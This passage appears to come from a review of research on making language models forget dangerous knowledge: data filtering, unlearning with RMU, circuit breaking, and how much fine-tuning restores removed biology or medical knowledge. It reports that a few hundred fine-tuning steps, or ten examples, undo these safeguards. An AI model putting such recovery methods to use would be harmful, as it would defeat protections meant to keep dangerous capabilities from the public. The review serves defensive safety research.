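Rathi and Radford's models also provide a control for the probe experiments described earlier. Linear probes separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, and the small gap closed as the models grew. The probes did much worse at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models mainly distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text.

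The model with medical tokens removed from its training data could still learn when to refuse. After training on examples, it refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it rarely refused ordinary requests. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

A probe can therefore identify a request's subject in a model that knows very little about it, so the harmfulness signal that Cao and colleagues found after fine-tuning isn't evidence of harmful knowledge.

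### Testing whether unlearning is reversible

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. Ideally, the result would behave like a model that was never trained on the relevant data. Pretraining such a model for comparison is expensive, so researchers usually check only whether accuracy has fallen on the target material but not elsewhere.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked for changes in a model's representations that would predict whether unlearned knowledge could return. They classified forgetting by whether it is reversible, meaning that brief retraining restores the lost performance, and whether it is catastrophic, meaning that the model also loses abilities it was supposed to keep. The goal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

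One set of experiments used gradient ascent, which changes a model's weights to make the target text less likely, to make the six-billion-parameter model Yi-6B unlearn 100 batches of text in succession. The model was then retrained on the same text. The main new measure was the mean PCA distance. For each layer, it takes the two directions along which the original model's representations vary most and measures how far the representations have shifted in that plane, then averages this distance over all layers.

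| Learning rate | Target accuracy after unlearning | Target accuracy after retraining | Other accuracy after retraining | Distance after unlearning | Distance after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 65.2% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on the target material and 65.5% on the rest. Accuracy collapsed at all three learning rates, so it predicted poorly which models would recover. The distance distinguished the models that would recover from the one that would not, before any retraining. CKA, the similarity score described earlier, also stayed high or recovered in the reversible cases and remained low in the irreversible one. The similarity between each layer's main direction of variation before and after unlearning followed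 the same pattern.

The irreversible case wasn't successful unlearning, though, because the model had lost almost everything else too. The table shows that these measures can distinguish partial from near-total damage to a model, but it doesn't show whether they can detect the removal of one subject.

Xu and colleagues came closer to the goal by updating only selected weights. In one run, target accuracy fell to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after retraining, while accuracy on other material ended at 58.3%. They call this "seemingly" irreversible because they retrained the model only on text it was supposed to remember. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten text was enough to restore performance.

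The distance in that run was 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 in the table's second row, where the model recovered completely. So no single distance marks the point where knowledge is gone. Xu and colleagues claim only that the measures predict recovery when the amount and source of retraining data are fixed. Like CKA, the measures also give most weight to directions with high variance.

### Noising and rerouting

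Two methods from 2024 were meant to make unlearning last by directly changing a model's representations of harmful text. Representation noising, proposed by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, trains the model so that these representations resemble random noise. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes representations of the text to be unlearned towards a random vector while preserving those of other text.

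Andy Zou and colleagues introduced representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking. The method trains small LoRA adapters that make each harmful representation perpendicular to the original one and leave harmless representations roughly unchanged. This is meant to scramble the information that later layers would need to produce a harmful answer.

A representation can be made perpendicular to the original without losing its information. In the invented example from the first section, the two harmful requests were at (3, 2) and (3, 4). If rerouting rotates both by 90 degrees, to (−2, 3) and (−4, 3), each is perpendicular to its old position, and later layers may no longer be able to use it. But the two requests are still 2 apart, and further training would only have to teach the model to use the rotated positions.

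Later evaluations found that such methods suppress knowledge well until someone trains the model further. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed this work and report that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer could consistently undo the existing techniques. In their own tests, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and slightly worse on the harder version of those questions. Fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, even when the training text came from Wikipedia.

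Circuit breaking's one advantage over filtering was that it stopped models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Using both methods together gave the broadest protection. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer.

### When toxic data makes toxicity easier to suppress

Filtering can also make a model harder to align. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text from pretraining made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it. In one case, removing about 9% of a dataset called the Pile reduced toxic generation by about 18% and toxicity identification by about 1%.

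In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that training on some toxic data makes toxicity easier to suppress. A network with more concepts than dimensions has to represent some concepts along overlapping directions. If two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), pushing a representation one unit along the first also moves it 0.6 units along the second. In tiny networks trained on artificial sequences, Li and colleagues found that rare concepts overlapped less with others as they became more common in the data.

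They then pretrained OLMo models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% of the total. Probes detected toxicity slightly better in the model with the most 4chan data than in the model with none. The table compares models with 0% and 10% toxic data on a test of toxic generation, where 100 is the most toxic.

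| Treatment after pretraining | No toxic data | 10% toxic data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Steering here means pushing the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model generates text. The base model trained with toxic data was more toxic than the clean model, as expected, but became less toxic than the clean model after every treatment. With weak steering, the two models' losses on ordinary text were almost equal, at 2.65 and 2.63. Strong steering raised the loss to 3.23 for the model trained with toxic data and to 2.88 for the clean model. Beyond 10% toxic data, the benefit of steering shrank.

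Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with toxic data also trained on more text overall. They didn't test how quickly toxicity returned after further training. Their models learned toxicity well and then suppressed it well, rather than removing it. In the DPO studies described earlier, the units that produce toxic words also remained after alignment.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. The words and ideas in an insult are common in text that no filter would remove, whereas the steps of a laboratory technique appear in relatively few documents. This would explain why filtering gave durable results for biology and mixed ones for toxicity, though no experiment has yet compared the two using the same model and filter.

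### The cost of recovery

A filtered model gives an estimate of how much training it takes to teach content for the first time, which is the benchmark for telling removed content from suppressed content. The table collects the available figures, including the ten-example result for an aligned model from the previous section and results from two late-2026 studies. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered viral proteins from the pretraining data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text.

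| Study and model size | State of the model | Cost of recovery | What counted as recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asif and Amiri, 8 billion | Aligned | 10 examples | Fulfilling 69–75% of harmful requests |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million | Unlearned with RMU | 13 million tokens | Unfiltered model's loss on biology |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million | Filtered, biology only | 85 million tokens | Same |
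| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million | Filtered, biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens | Same |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million | Reserved weights deleted | 92 million tokens | Same |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion | Filtered | 0.10 million tokens | Unfiltered model's loss on medical papers |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion | Filtered, then unlearned with RMU | 0.15 million tokens | Same |
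| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion | Filtered by token | 0.23 million tokens | Same |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion | Filtered and suppressed during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens | Same |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion | Filtered | Resisted about 300 million tokens | Accuracy on dangerous biology |
| Maiwald and colleagues, up to 3 billion | Filtered | About $80 of computing for the largest | Lost performance on viral proteins |

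No study put aligned, unlearned and filtered versions of one model through the same training, so figures can be compared only within a study. Training on ten examples restored the aligned model's willingness to comply, which isn't a measure of knowledge.

In the clearest comparison between unlearning and filtering, by Shilov and colleagues, the unlearned model needed 13 million tokens to relearn the knowledge, about 14% of the 92 million that the strictly filtered model needed to learn it for the first time. By this measure, RMU mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it. The answer depends heavily on the choice of control, however. In Rathi and Radford's experiments at 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed a thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained with medical tokens removed, but two-thirds as many as the model trained with medical documents removed.

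The two studies that measured recovery in tokens also disagree widely about how much text it takes to teach a filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 0.10 million tokens is roughly the length of a novel, which is far too little to teach medicine. Their unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so a filtered model fine-tuned on medical papers could probably match its loss on such papers partly by picking up their style, without matching its medical knowledge.

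Slow recovery doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that made the removed medical documents less likely. The resulting model needed 20 times as many tokens to recover as a model trained with filtering alone. Part of this difference may come from the extra steps suppressing medical knowledge that the filter had missed. The extra steps may also have made medicine harder to learn, in which case recovery would take more training than teaching the subject to an untouched model. On medical questions, the method's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest fine-tuning runs.

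### Learning speed and knowledge

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenge the use of recovery time as a measure of what a model knows. Two sets of weights can give identical outputs for every input and still learn at different speeds. Suppose one model multiplies its input by a weight *w* of 2, and another multiplies it by 10*u*, with *u* equal to 0.2. Both double the input, but a gradient step at the same learning rate changes the second model's output 100 times as much, because the gradient for *u* is ten times as large and any change in *u* has ten times the effect on the output.

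They also construct a model whose representation is the same for every input, so no probe could extract any information from it. The model still recovers the target behaviour in one training step because useful features survive in the layers below. A model can therefore learn a subject quickly even when one of its representations contains no information about that subject.

Rosati and colleagues tested the argument on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models. They rewrote each model's weights without changing its outputs, then fine-tuned the models for 293 steps on questions about dangerous biology.

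| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model closed the gap on the training questions. Rewriting the unfiltered model made it look more resistant than the original filtered model on new questions, even though the rewritten model had lost no knowledge. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to make a model resist fine-tuning.

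The results on new questions are less one-sided. The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models narrowed from about 15 points to 6, and with only three runs of each, the remaining gap could be noise or a real effect of filtering. The experiment was also far shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps, and it used plain gradient descent, so the theory doesn't automatically extend to other training methods. It also compared a filtered model rewritten to learn faster with the original unfiltered model. Comparing the fastest-learning version of each would give a better estimate of how much the missing biology slows recovery.
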